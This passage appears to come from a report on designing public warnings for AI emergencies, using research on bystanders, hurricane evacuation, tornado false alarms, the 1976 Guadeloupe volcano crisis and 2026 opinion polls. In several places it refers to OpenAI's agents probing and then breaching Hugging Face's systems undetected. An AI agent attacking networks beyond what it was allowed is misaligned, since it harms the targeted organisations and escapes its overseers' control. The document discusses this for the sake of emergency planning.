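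Grace points out that nobody in these experiments was in danger, so the people who stayed were right. Three people who all see smoke and doubt that it is dangerous have more evidence between them than one person has, and the lone participants may be the ones overreacting. Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. Adetooto, Woo and colleagues call delay before leaving a leading cause of deaths in fires, but say researchers do not yet understand how much of the delay is due to social influence. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all in the restaurant. By some accounts, diners had wanted to finish their meals, but Grace is unsure how well supported that explanation is.

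A study of video footage from several countries seems to contradict the 1968 results. The podcast Skeptoid quotes its finding that bystanders usually step in during public fights, and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. A commenter in the forum thread *Can someone check this link out* noted that a crowd makes it safer to break up a fight but not much safer to report smoke. Acting on an AI warning is more like reporting smoke, because a hospital that disconnects its computers gains no physical safety when others do the same.

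### Yudkowsky's fire alarm and Grace's reply

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the smoke-filled room experiment in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He was answering people who wanted to put off work on AGI's dangers until it was clearly near.

Yudkowsky notes that people hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door but walk out when an alarm rings, even though smoke is better evidence of fire because most alarms are false. He infers that they hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the fire. An alarm removes the fear by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody loses face by leaving.

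Yudkowsky then argues that no development in AI can do the same. Whenever a machine masters something impressive, people can reply that the task was easier than it looked, as they could when a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Experts cannot settle how far away AGI is, because they judge the distance by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and only people inside the leading project know how far it has got. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky concludes that people will be able to dispute the signs until AGI exists, and that anyone who waits until it is socially safe to act will wait too long.

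Grace tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that alarms remove that fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing and people who were with others still stayed seated. Kinateder and Warren's results support her, since 22 of the 25 people beside a passive companion in the real room ignored a genuine alarm. Grace thinks alarms help in several smaller ways, none of which depends on everyone being convinced at the same moment. Alarms wake people who are asleep, are painfully loud, and give a nervous person something more objective to point to than a hunch. In a school or dormitory, people also know that the authorities will make trouble for anyone who stays.

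She also argues that societies have become cautious about other dangers without such a moment. A few people were worried about the ozone layer and investigating it before the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and national bans on the gases responsible followed. A handful of scientists worried about particular experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their concern led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed them to the end. Nuclear weapons fit her argument less well, because the bombing of Hiroshima looks like a single moment that nobody could dispute. Grace replies that Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki, so even Hiroshima did not make everyone act at once. She admits that she knows little about this case.

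Grace's examples are good evidence that caution can grow while people are still arguing about the danger, but weaker evidence that it grows fast enough. Grace says the process does not look obviously up to the challenge of AI. Her examples are also about policy, whereas people may have only hours to respond to a public warning.

Grace also observes, more usefully for planners, that fire alarms are designed by people, who decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should then do. Yudkowsky looked for an alarm among the achievements of AI systems, and he may be right that none exists there. A government can still build one by agreeing beforehand what will trigger an alert and what recipients should do. Going by the laboratory results, the alarm's success would also depend on whether the people around each recipient respond.

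### What the events of 2026 add

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI capabilities might soon develop faster than anyone could understand or control, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and soon passed 1,200. Researchers also resigned publicly that year, and laboratories paused some of their training.

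The letter counts against part of Yudkowsky's forecast. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep dismissing such worries almost until AGI arrived. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories. By then, senior people in the industry could evidently express concern without looking foolish. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, which is the effect Yudkowsky attributes to a fire alarm.

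Yudkowsky was more accurate in expecting people to keep disagreeing about what to do. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, signed the letter but wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that the letter came about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The incident led more people to speak up, but they agreed only on asking for better tools, which fits Grace's picture of gradual escalation better than it fits a fire alarm.

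Some people who heard about the letter probably didn't learn what the signatories wanted. According to the headline on Gold's article, they called for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi stresses that they asked for mechanisms to use in future, not a change of pace now. By contrast, a family that sees the neighbours loading a car doesn't rely on a headline to know what they are doing.

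### Worried insiders and departing neighbours

A mother in Kansas who sees the family across the street run for their cellar learns that people facing the same tornado think it is time to act. She can also see what they are doing, and she can do it too.

Someone who reads that more than a thousand AI employees have signed a letter learns that well-informed people are worried about the years ahead. This may help him answer the PADM's first question, whether there is a real threat. But he does not learn whether he is in danger this week or what he could do about it, because the signatories were asking a government to act. Seeing that they still work on AI could even reassure him, since they presumably think it is safe to continue for now.

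Someone who resigns gives up more than someone who signs a statement, so a resignation is better evidence that the person means it, but a household has no equivalent step to take. A pause in training comes closest to a protective action, since a laboratory gives up time and money to reduce a risk. Whatever the company's motives, the public cannot see a pause and knows of it only if someone announces it. When training resumes, people may take that as an all-clear, even if nobody has fixed the problem.

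A planner can mention such events to explain why the government takes a hazard seriously, but they should not count as social cues in the sense hurricane researchers use. Those researchers measured whether people saw others like themselves leaving.

### Making protective steps visible

Most protective actions that an AI warning might recommend are invisible to others. Neighbours cannot tell that a clinic has disconnected its servers or that a family has stopped using an AI service. A town where half of all organisations have followed the warning looks the same as a town where none has, so people who look around for confirmation see no one responding, as if they were with a companion who ignored an alarm. A rush to withdraw cash would be visible, however, and passers-by who saw the queue could decide to join it.

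Officials can correct some of this by asking organisations to announce what they have done. A bank that switches off an automated service could say so on its home page and at its branches, with the time and the reason. A health ministry could circulate the names of hospitals that have disconnected, if those hospitals agree, because a hospital director will probably care more about what other hospitals do than about a national total. Announcing early percentages would be risky, because if one hospital in ten has disconnected, the other nine learn that staying connected is normal. Naming the hospitals that have disconnected is just as accurate and does not have this effect.

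Visible examples help people who take others' calm as evidence of safety more than they help people who are embarrassed to act or who assume that somebody else will. Grace's remedy for embarrassment and for leaving it to others is the fire warden. In another filmed experiment she describes, people who had sat through an alarm responded very quickly when a person in a vest told them to go. The equivalent for an AI emergency would be a named person in each hospital, bank or power company with the authority to disconnect its systems and a written rule about when to do it. Managers should write the rule well before any emergency, when nobody will think them fearful for being cautious. The person who follows it can then say that the rule required it.

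Grace's suggestion of smaller rooms may be worth adapting for households. She expects people to find it easier to voice concern to one other person than to a crowd, so a warning could ask recipients to carry out the step and then ring one relative or neighbour to say they have done it. People will be ringing each other anyway while they mill, and this would give them something useful to pass on.

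Nobody has tried these measures in an AI emergency. The laboratory evidence comes from experiments in which a companion stood next to the participant, and a name on a list or a voice on the phone may well have less influence. The measures are still easy enough to include in a plan, and planners can test them in exercises.

### When officials carry on as usual

The passive actor in Kinateder and Warren's experiment kept working during the alarm but never said it was false. Officials could undermine a warning in the same way. If a minister told hospitals to stop using an AI service while her own department was still using it, hospital staff would soon notice, and many would conclude that the advice was a formality.

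Officials can still speak calmly, as long as people can see them doing what they ask of others. A government should therefore take the protective step on its own systems before or when it issues the warning, and say so in the message. If some systems have to stay connected, perhaps because they run the emergency services, it should name them in the message and explain why before somebody else points them out.

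The finding that people act when they see others act also applies to AI hazards, because it depends on how people respond to one another and not on the kind of threat. Before a hurricane, people see traffic and boarded-up windows without the authorities having to arrange these cues. In a quiet AI emergency they will mostly see others doing nothing, so a plan has to specify who will act first, who will make that public and how soon after the alert.

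## Recipients who have never lived through the hazard

People who have been through a hurricane know what to do and roughly what happens if they don't, even when their neighbours carry on as usual. Hardly anyone knows this much about an AI hazard. Many believe that people don't take a danger seriously until they have experienced it. If so, the first public warning about an AI emergency will work poorly, however well officials write it.

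### Experience on the hurricane coast

Huang pooled 17 studies of real evacuations, with 11,660 respondents in total, that tested whether people with previous hurricane experience were more likely to leave. The average correlation between experience and leaving was .02, with a 95% confidence interval from −.06 to .09. If half of all households had experience and half left, a correlation of .02 would mean that 51 percent of experienced households left, compared with 49 percent of the others. Four of the studies found that experienced people were significantly more likely to evacuate, one found that they were significantly less likely to, and twelve found no significant difference.

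The average effect may be so small partly because "experience" covers very different events. A family that spent a night on its roof and a family that slept through the storm have both experienced a hurricane, but they have probably drawn different lessons. If some people learn to leave and others to stay, the two effects cancel out.

Some studies measured what Huang calls "unnecessary" evacuation, which means leaving an area that the hurricane then missed. Across five studies with 2,055 respondents, its average correlation with leaving in a later storm is −.06, with an interval from −.15 to .04. In the invented survey, 47 percent of households that had once evacuated unnecessarily would leave again, compared with 53 percent of the others. The interval includes zero, but four of the five studies found a significant negative effect, so the average doesn't prove that people who evacuate unnecessarily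 are just as likely to leave the next time. Huang also requires at least six studies before trusting a pooled figure, and this one has five.

Experience may still matter indirectly. Huang analysed surveys of households that had faced hurricanes Katrina and Rita and found that experience influenced how much wind and flood damage people expected. National Weather Service information that reached people through the news and official warnings had similar effects. This is encouraging for AI warnings because it suggests that good information can partly substitute for experience.

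None of these studies tested how people respond to a completely new hazard, because all the participants lived where hurricanes are familiar. Someone on the Texas coast who has never been through a hurricane has still seen the footage, heard the neighbours' stories and probably knows which road leads inland. The .02 would be the same whether people who had never heard of hurricanes evacuated at a rate of 10 percent or 90 percent, because no one like them was in the data. The figure is good evidence that personal experience adds little for people who already know about a hazard, but planners can't use it to predict how people will respond to a hazard that is new to everyone.

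### Threats that nobody had experienced

Cold War air raid sirens provide a closer test. Mack and Baker's *The occasion instant* (1961) examines how residents responded when sirens sounded unexpectedly in Oakland, Washington and Chicago during the 1950s. In Chicago, the fire commissioner had ordered the sirens to celebrate the White Sox winning baseball's American League. Nobody had lived through an air raid in these cities, and most people who heard the sirens did not take shelter.

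People who were equally inexperienced responded differently to the siren, so inexperience alone does not explain their responses. An essay on Bunk, a history website, says one of the most significant influences on whether people took the siren seriously was whether they thought war was likely. Those who saw little tension between the powers could dismiss it. The essay calls this reasoning plausible but fallacious, because most people have no idea what is happening on the other side of the world at a given moment. People would similarly judge an AI warning by what they already believed AI systems could do, though few of them would know what had just happened inside a frontier developer.

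The National Academies committee cites the siren study as part of the evidence that people wait for their families before they act, and that they respond more readily when their surroundings confirm the danger. Planners can therefore expect both tendencies when recipients know a threat only from hearsay.

Three Mile Island is the clearest evidence that people can act on warnings about a hazard they have never experienced. Residents left in large numbers although they had never been through a reactor accident. Few of the families who ignored advice about radon had knowingly experienced its effects either, so inexperience can't explain why the residents acted and these families did not.

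Phone alerts offer more recent evidence. *Disaster Warnings in Your Pocket* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports that mock alerts and tweets about an unfamiliar hazard left participants confused, frightened and wanting to know more. Participants often found the messages impersonal and hard to believe. People who are frightened but have learned nothing useful have a reason to act but don't know how, which is roughly what happened in Hawaii.

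Bean and colleagues held four focus groups with 31 people in total, and interviewed 31 people who thought aloud as they read the messages. These methods are good for finding out why a message confuses people. But the study had no comparison group reading equally short alerts about a familiar hazard such as a flood, so it can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar hazard from the effect of a 90-character limit. The participants also didn't have to act on the messages.

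People can also dismiss warnings about familiar hazards. The committee describes a study in which people looked at phone alerts and tweets about floods, blizzards, hurricanes, gas leaks and tornadoes. They were more inclined to share a message with a dismissive comment if it was about floods, although they took all five hazards seriously enough to share most of the messages. People may dismiss floods because they know them, or think they do.

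Knowledge seems to be more useful than experience. The committee reports that people are more likely to act promptly if they know about the hazard, how to protect themselves from it and how a warning would reach them. One of the studies it cites concerned botulism, a form of food poisoning that few people have had. Officials can teach all three things before an emergency, but there is little research on how to word the eventual warning. Even for tsunamis, Sutton and colleagues (2018) wrote that little research provided guidance on how to design effective messages and what to include in them.

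### How a near miss can make people less careful

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by chance or intervention, did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how people make decisions under risk, have found that near misses often make people less cautious.

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin gave people hypothetical decisions. Participants who were told that earlier storms had come close without damaging their property were less likely to buy flood insurance than those who weren't told this. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, participants decided whether to evacuate, and near-miss information still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability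 of damage. The researchers concluded that people mistake good luck for resilience.

The same three researchers showed a year later, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People take more risks afterwards if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. In a hurricane scenario, a detail such as a tree falling on the neighbour's car could make people notice how close they had come to harm. The pattern also appeared in scenarios about Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

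In these experiments, unlike the evacuation surveys, researchers chose at random who learned about a near miss, so any difference in behaviour was unlikely to come from differences between people who have survived storms and people who haven't. But the storms were imaginary, and the effect may not be the same size in a real evacuation. Near misses are still a plausible explanation for why hurricane experience has almost no average effect, since many coastal residents have been through a storm that spared them.

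AI will produce near misses too, and people can't learn from the ones they don't hear about. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, OpenAI's agents were testing Hugging Face's defences by 13 May 2026, two months before the July breach, apparently without getting in. An independent researcher found the traces only after the breach, and said OpenAI had missed an opportunity to prevent it by failing to detect the activity in May.

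### The dispute over false alarms

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. Officials often worry that false alarms will lead people to ignore the next warning. Tornadoes are the best hazard for testing this, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found strong evidence for the effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They analysed tornadoes in the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2004, accounting for other influences on casualties. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) higher, they estimated that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more.

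Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard the warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues came closer by surveying people who had been under a warning, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But residents' own estimates of how often warnings were false did not match the official rate and did not predict what they did. This is odd because, if false alarms make people stop trusting warnings, one would expect the people who thought they had experienced the most to be the least responsive.

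JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Their four surveys covered 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they would take protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would shelter. Respondents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

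The casualty study measures the most important outcome, but it compares places, so it offers only indirect evidence of what people there were thinking. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, but people may say they would shelter and then not do so. It seems reasonable to conclude that frequent false alarms probably lead to some deaths, that the effect isn't large enough to appear in every study, and that researchers don't know how it happens. This justifies some effort to avoid false alarms, but not withholding a well-founded warning because it might turn out to be wrong.

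The numbers from tornado research can't be applied directly to AI, because they come from comparing places where people have received many warnings, whereas a government might issue one AI warning in several years. If that warning is false, the false alarm rate is 100%.

It may also be hard to tell whether an AI warning was false. After a tornado warning, people can find out whether a tornado touched down. But suppose a government tells hospitals to disconnect their computers because an AI system is about to attack them, and nothing happens. The attack may never have been coming, or disconnecting may have stopped it. A hospital manager can't tell which, and after a difficult night working on paper may well decide that the warning was false, even if it prevented serious harm. Officials should therefore soon publish what they knew, what they think would have happened and how sure they are.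 If they were wrong, they should say so, because passing a mistake off as a near miss would give people even less reason to believe the next warning.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 act as experience

People who have never been in a hurricane learn about hurricanes from others. News of the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026 could in principle teach people about AI hazards in the same way. If it has, people should now find a warning about an out-of-control AI system easier to believe than they would have a year ago.

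Opinion polls are the nearest thing to evidence, but polls with different wording are hard to compare, as Max Roser explains in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). From 22 to 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned and 37 percent chose the middle option. From 9 to 13 October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57 percent chose bad. The five-point difference does not show that concern rose between June and October, because the pollsters asked different questions and Ipsos offered no comparable middle answer for people with mixed feelings.

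Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. The table gives four such comparisons, two from Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, one from Reuters' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and one from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The March figure in the Quinnipiac comparison comes from Roser. The wording follows the published reports closely but does not always match the questionnaire.

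| View | Earlier result | Later result | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, poll ending 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults in September |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac) | 55%, 19 to 23 March 2026 | 53%, published 30 September 2026 | 1,397 adults in March |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos) | Roughly the same as later, August 2025 | 62%, poll ending 5 October 2026 | 3,526 registered voters in October |
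| The government should not use AI to determine the target of a military strike (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, poll ending 5 October 2026 | 3,526 registered voters in October |

The 39 percent reading was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March, but the rise from 36 percent may be due to chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), which is larger than the 3-point rise. Quinnipiac's figure moved two points the other way, and its pollsters called it little changed.

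The question about AI getting out of control is the most relevant to the incidents, and the answers hardly changed in fourteen months. Opposition to AI choosing military targets rose by eight points over the same period, so opinion about AI was not fixed. Perhaps the people most likely to be persuaded that AI could escape control already believed it in 2025. Or an attack on a company most people had never heard of, with no visible effect on their lives, may not have struck them as a sign of danger to humankind.

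People may have learned a narrower lesson, that AI can break into secure computer systems. In the October survey, which ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes in more detail, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking such systems, compared with 65 percent for many jobs disappearing and 33 percent for human extinction. This is what one would expect if they had learned it from a summer of news about AI agents breaking into networks, but without a figure from the spring, nobody can say whether they thought so already. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and only 33 percent about AI agents acting autonomously, the danger the Hugging Face attack illustrated.

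### Why polls cannot isolate the effect of the incidents

Even a large change between two polls would not show that the incidents caused it. The comparison between August and September is the weakest, because OpenAI had already disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. People who answered in August could have known about the attack, so their answers can't serve as a baseline.

The longer comparisons span the attack, but they also span other events. By late September, AI researchers had resigned in public, company leaders had called for a slowdown and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Reuters reports that 69 percent of respondents had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Some events could have raised concern while others lowered it, so an unchanged figure doesn't prove that the incidents had no effect. Every American could have heard the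 news, so no group's answers can show what opinion would have been without it.

A survey already under way when news breaks can do better, because researchers can compare people who answered just before with those who answered just after. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a panel of 1,320 adults about AI that summer, but it finished on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure.

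A survey experiment would be better still. Researchers would show a random half of the participants an account of an AI incident and the other half an unrelated story, then ask both groups how they would respond to a warning. No one seems to have published such an experiment on the incidents of 2026. The nearest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more.

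The result suggests that beliefs about AI can change quickly in people who are new to the subject, which would matter for a warning. But people who attend a talk on AI risk are unlikely to resemble the public, and there was no comparison group. The audience had spent an evening listening to a sustained argument, whereas most people heard of the Hugging Face attack as one news story among many. The researchers measured estimates and priorities, but did not test whether people would act to protect themselves.

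### Concern, support for policy and action

Public concern about AI is high, and a planner who looks at the level of concern rather than the change in it might conclude that the public is ready for a warning. When Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 73 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view in a survey of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a polling centre, from 24 to 28 September.

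Concern is different from support for a policy. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Since only 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 13 percent supported the standards without sharing that concern. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which used a statistical model of how survey answers depend on one another, likewise found that awareness and concern did not translate directly into support for regulation. Support depended heavily on whether people thought the European Union's existing rules went far enough.

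Supporting a policy is even further from taking protective action. A voter who backs safety standards asks the government to make companies do something, and gives up little herself in the short term. To follow a warning, she must stop using a service or disconnect a computer immediately, and she may lose money. The polls did not measure whether people would do that. Concern seems to have little effect on people's everyday behavior. Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured, according to the title of Quinnipiac's March report, which Roser lists among his sources.

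Part of the explanation may be that people see AI as a bigger problem for others than for themselves. In the October survey, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, while 49 percent said it was bad for them personally. A poll question about humankind doesn't measure whether people expect to be harmed themselves, an expectation associated with evacuating from a storm. Someone can worry about human extinction without thinking that the accounting software at her clinic is dangerous today.

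The polls are still somewhat useful to planners. In the siren study, people who thought war was possible were more inclined to take the alarm seriously. If the same holds for AI, the many people who don't find the basic idea absurd would be more inclined to believe a warning in late 2026 that the threat is real. They would still need to find out whether it concerns them and what to do.

### What inexperience should change in a plan

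People who have never lived through an AI emergency do not know what the hazard can do to them or what they can do about it. A first warning about an AI hazard has to explain both in plain terms, whereas a hurricane warning can leave much of this out. Planners should not assume that inexperience will lead people to ignore the warning.

Ideally, people would hear about an AI hazard before they received a warning about it. Governments can tell the public in advance which agency would issue an AI warning, how it would arrive and what people might need to do. Hospitals, banks and power companies can also practise. If a hospital disconnects its records system for an hour on a quiet Sunday, its staff can learn where the paper forms are and who has to approve disconnecting it, even though they have not experienced an AI attack. Organisers need to label exercises clearly, because people who have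 heard many tests may mistake a real alarm for another test.

When officials mention an earlier incident in a warning, they should describe the harm it could have done and what prevented it, as far as they know. A warning that says "The intruders were stopped before they reached patient records" is more likely to encourage precautions if officials add that the intruders had already obtained a password that would have let them in. If investigators don't know how close the incident came to causing harm, officials should say so.

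## Issuing a warning while experts disagree

When experts disagree, officials will find it hard to follow the advice to be certain and consistent and to tell people that experts agree on the protective action. In a 2014 article that the National Academies committee quotes, Sutton and colleagues tell officials to state the facts with certainty "even in circumstances in which there is ambiguity". But an official can't honestly say that experts agree without first checking that they do.

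Experts can disagree about how likely the harm is, how it would come about, or what people should do now. A planner who hears only that "experts disagree" can't tell whether they disagree about what to do. Suppose investigators find an AI agent in the network of a company that supplies software to hospitals. One expert thinks the agent will probably go on to attack the hospitals, while another doubts it. They may also disagree about whether it would get in with stolen passwords or through a tampered software update. Both could still want hospitals to cut their connection to the supplier tonight. Two experts who both put the chance of an attack at 5 percent could also give opposite advice, because one worries more about patients in a hospital that has lost access to its records.

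### The volcano in Guadeloupe

La Soufrière is a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) describe what scientists told the authorities there, and when. Earthquakes under the volcano had been growing more frequent for a year before it exploded on 8 July 1976. About 25,000 people left without an official order, but almost all returned within two weeks.

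The scientists disagreed about what was driving the explosions. If heat was only turning groundwater into steam, the volcano would throw out old rock and ash, as it had in 1956. If fresh magma was rising, the volcano might erupt as violently as Montagne Pelée had in 1902 on nearby Martinique. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Institut de Physique du Globe in Paris, saw no sign of magma and called the probability of such an eruption extremely low. He left for Ecuador on 26 July. On 10 August, John Tomblin, who headed a seismic research unit in Trinidad, put the probability that magma was present at 0.25, and the probability of a large eruption if it was present at 0.5. Together, these give a one in eight chance of a large magmatic eruption.

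Within days, scientists identified what they took to be fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant magma was close to the surface. On 15 August, Tomblin, the volcanologist Robert Brousse and Michel Feuillard, the head of the local observatory, told officials that the process was irreversible and that people had to leave the danger area. The préfet, who represented the French government on the island, ordered 73,600 people out in less than 24 hours. About 2,000 refused to leave. The next day the préfet put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

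Tazieff returned on 29 August and contradicted Brousse. An explosion at the summit injured him the next day, and the day after that he said people could go back to work in the daytime without immediate risk. In mid-September, the institute's new director, Claude Allègre, and a colleague ruled out any optimistic interpretation in an official report. Four days later, the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States reported no fresh glass in the July ash. The glass that had caused alarm came from an eruption in about 1530.

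In October the institute dismissed Tazieff as head of its observatories, and in November he and Allègre debated each other on television. *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008) reports that the disagreement led the préfet to turn to an international committee. The committee endorsed the August evacuation but judged that the direct risk was now low, and it advised that people return. The evacuation ended in December. The volcano exploded nine more times early in 1977, but the large eruption never came. Nobody died, and the evacuation cost about $342 million.

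Much of this was reasonable. In 2007, seven volcanologists supplied probabilities for a statistical model to estimate what the observations available in 1976 had implied. For 31 August, the model gave an average probability of 0.5 for no eruption and about 0.4 for a magmatic one. The volcanologists had some benefit of hindsight and said they could not fully put themselves back in the mindset of the time. Still, a 40 percent chance of a magmatic eruption is ample reason to move people, and Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evidence could have supported the evacuation. The préfet had a good case for acting under uncertainty, but with his figure of 1 in 10,000 he presented it as a near-certain forecast, which the evidence could not have supported. This can happen when an official applies the advice about certainty to the hazard itself.

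Komorowski, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States*, report that the authorities demanded one clear answer from the scientists rather than a range of more and less likely outcomes. Scientists also bypassed the authorities and argued their case directly to journalists. Some islanders still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and many suspect that it served an existing policy of moving port business from Basse-Terre to another town. The scientists' quarrel can't fully explain these views, since resentment of mainland France was much older. The evacuation also became known beyond the island as a false alarm. In 1996, the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes : Eruption Roulette* used it as an example of dire warnings that had not come true.

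The dispute about magma mattered a great deal for people farther from the volcano. But Komorowski and colleagues argue that people who lived closest to it or downwind had to leave whatever was driving the eruption, because of the gas and falling ash. Officials could have given them that reason without settling the dispute.

Officials also could not have waited for the scientists to settle the dispute. Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues called the episode a "still-born magmatic eruption" in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (1983), which is now the more widely accepted view, though Allègre had been a party to the dispute. In 1992 other researchers were still proposing a rival explanation, in which groundwater became trapped and built up pressure without any change in the magma.

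Volcanologists have since written rules for such disputes. In *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises*, Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues (1999) advise scientific teams to speak in public with a single voice, because bickering leads officials and the public to distrust all scientists. To do this without feigning agreement, the team asks each member for the probability of each outcome and combines the answers, and everyone agrees beforehand to support the result. If serious differences remain, a neutral spokesperson presents them. Newhall and colleagues add that people in some countries mistake uncertainty for incompetence, while people in others would see perfect consensus as a sure sign of a cover-up.

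A government could use this procedure with a small group of experts who have examined the evidence of an AI intrusion, but it can't bind every AI researcher on social media. Some of them will probably contradict the warning soon after it goes out, and the official who issued it will be in a better position if it already mentioned the disagreement.

### Rival numbers or one range

Combining experts' estimates replaces two different figures with a single statement, often a range. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people react differently when experts give conflicting but precise figures than when they agree on an imprecise range.

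Smithson (1999, *Conflict aversion*) found in three studies that people generally preferred two sources that agreed on something vague to two that contradicted each other, even when the information was equivalent. Participants also judged the contradictory sources less credible. Smithson's possible explanations are that disagreement may make people suspect that a source is untrustworthy, and that it forces them to disagree with at least one expert.

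His results for bad outcomes matter more for warnings, but they are less clear. When the possible outcome was negative, people's preferences split almost evenly. When a negative outcome was likely, they tended to prefer conflicting sources, possibly because one of the two experts offered some hope. But people found conflicting sources less credible whether the outcome was good or bad. Gajdos and Vergnaud note in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* that the participants were students.

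In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers what premium they would charge to cover 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, if each damaged home would cost the company $100,000. Two risk-modelling firms estimated the probability of damage. Either both said 1 percent, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, or one said 0.5 percent and the other 2 percent.

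On average, the insurers wanted premiums 25 to 30 percent higher when the probability was uncertain than when both firms said 1 percent. Much of this increase could come from averaging rather than a dislike of uncertainty. The average of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer who used that figure would charge 25 percent more.

The range and the conflict have the same midpoint, so averaging can't explain any difference in what insurers charged for them. For one-year contracts, insurers charged 8.5 percent more for conflict than for the range when insuring against floods, 13.9 percent more for hurricanes, and 8.3 percent less for fire. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers see little ambiguity in fire because they have so much data on it. AI hazards are more like hurricanes in this respect, but the differences are small and change direction, so they are weak evidence of a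 general rule. An earlier study of French actuaries by Cabantous did find an aversion to conflict.

*Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (2019) extended these experiments with two studies in which people saw samples of outcomes that were themselves uncertain. Their aversion to conflict did not decrease. None of this research tested warnings or required participants to leave home or disconnect a computer. Insurers who charge more when experts disagree are treating the danger as greater, so disagreement may make some people more cautious even as it lowers their trust. That would fit the large evacuation that followed contradictory official statements at Three Mile Island.

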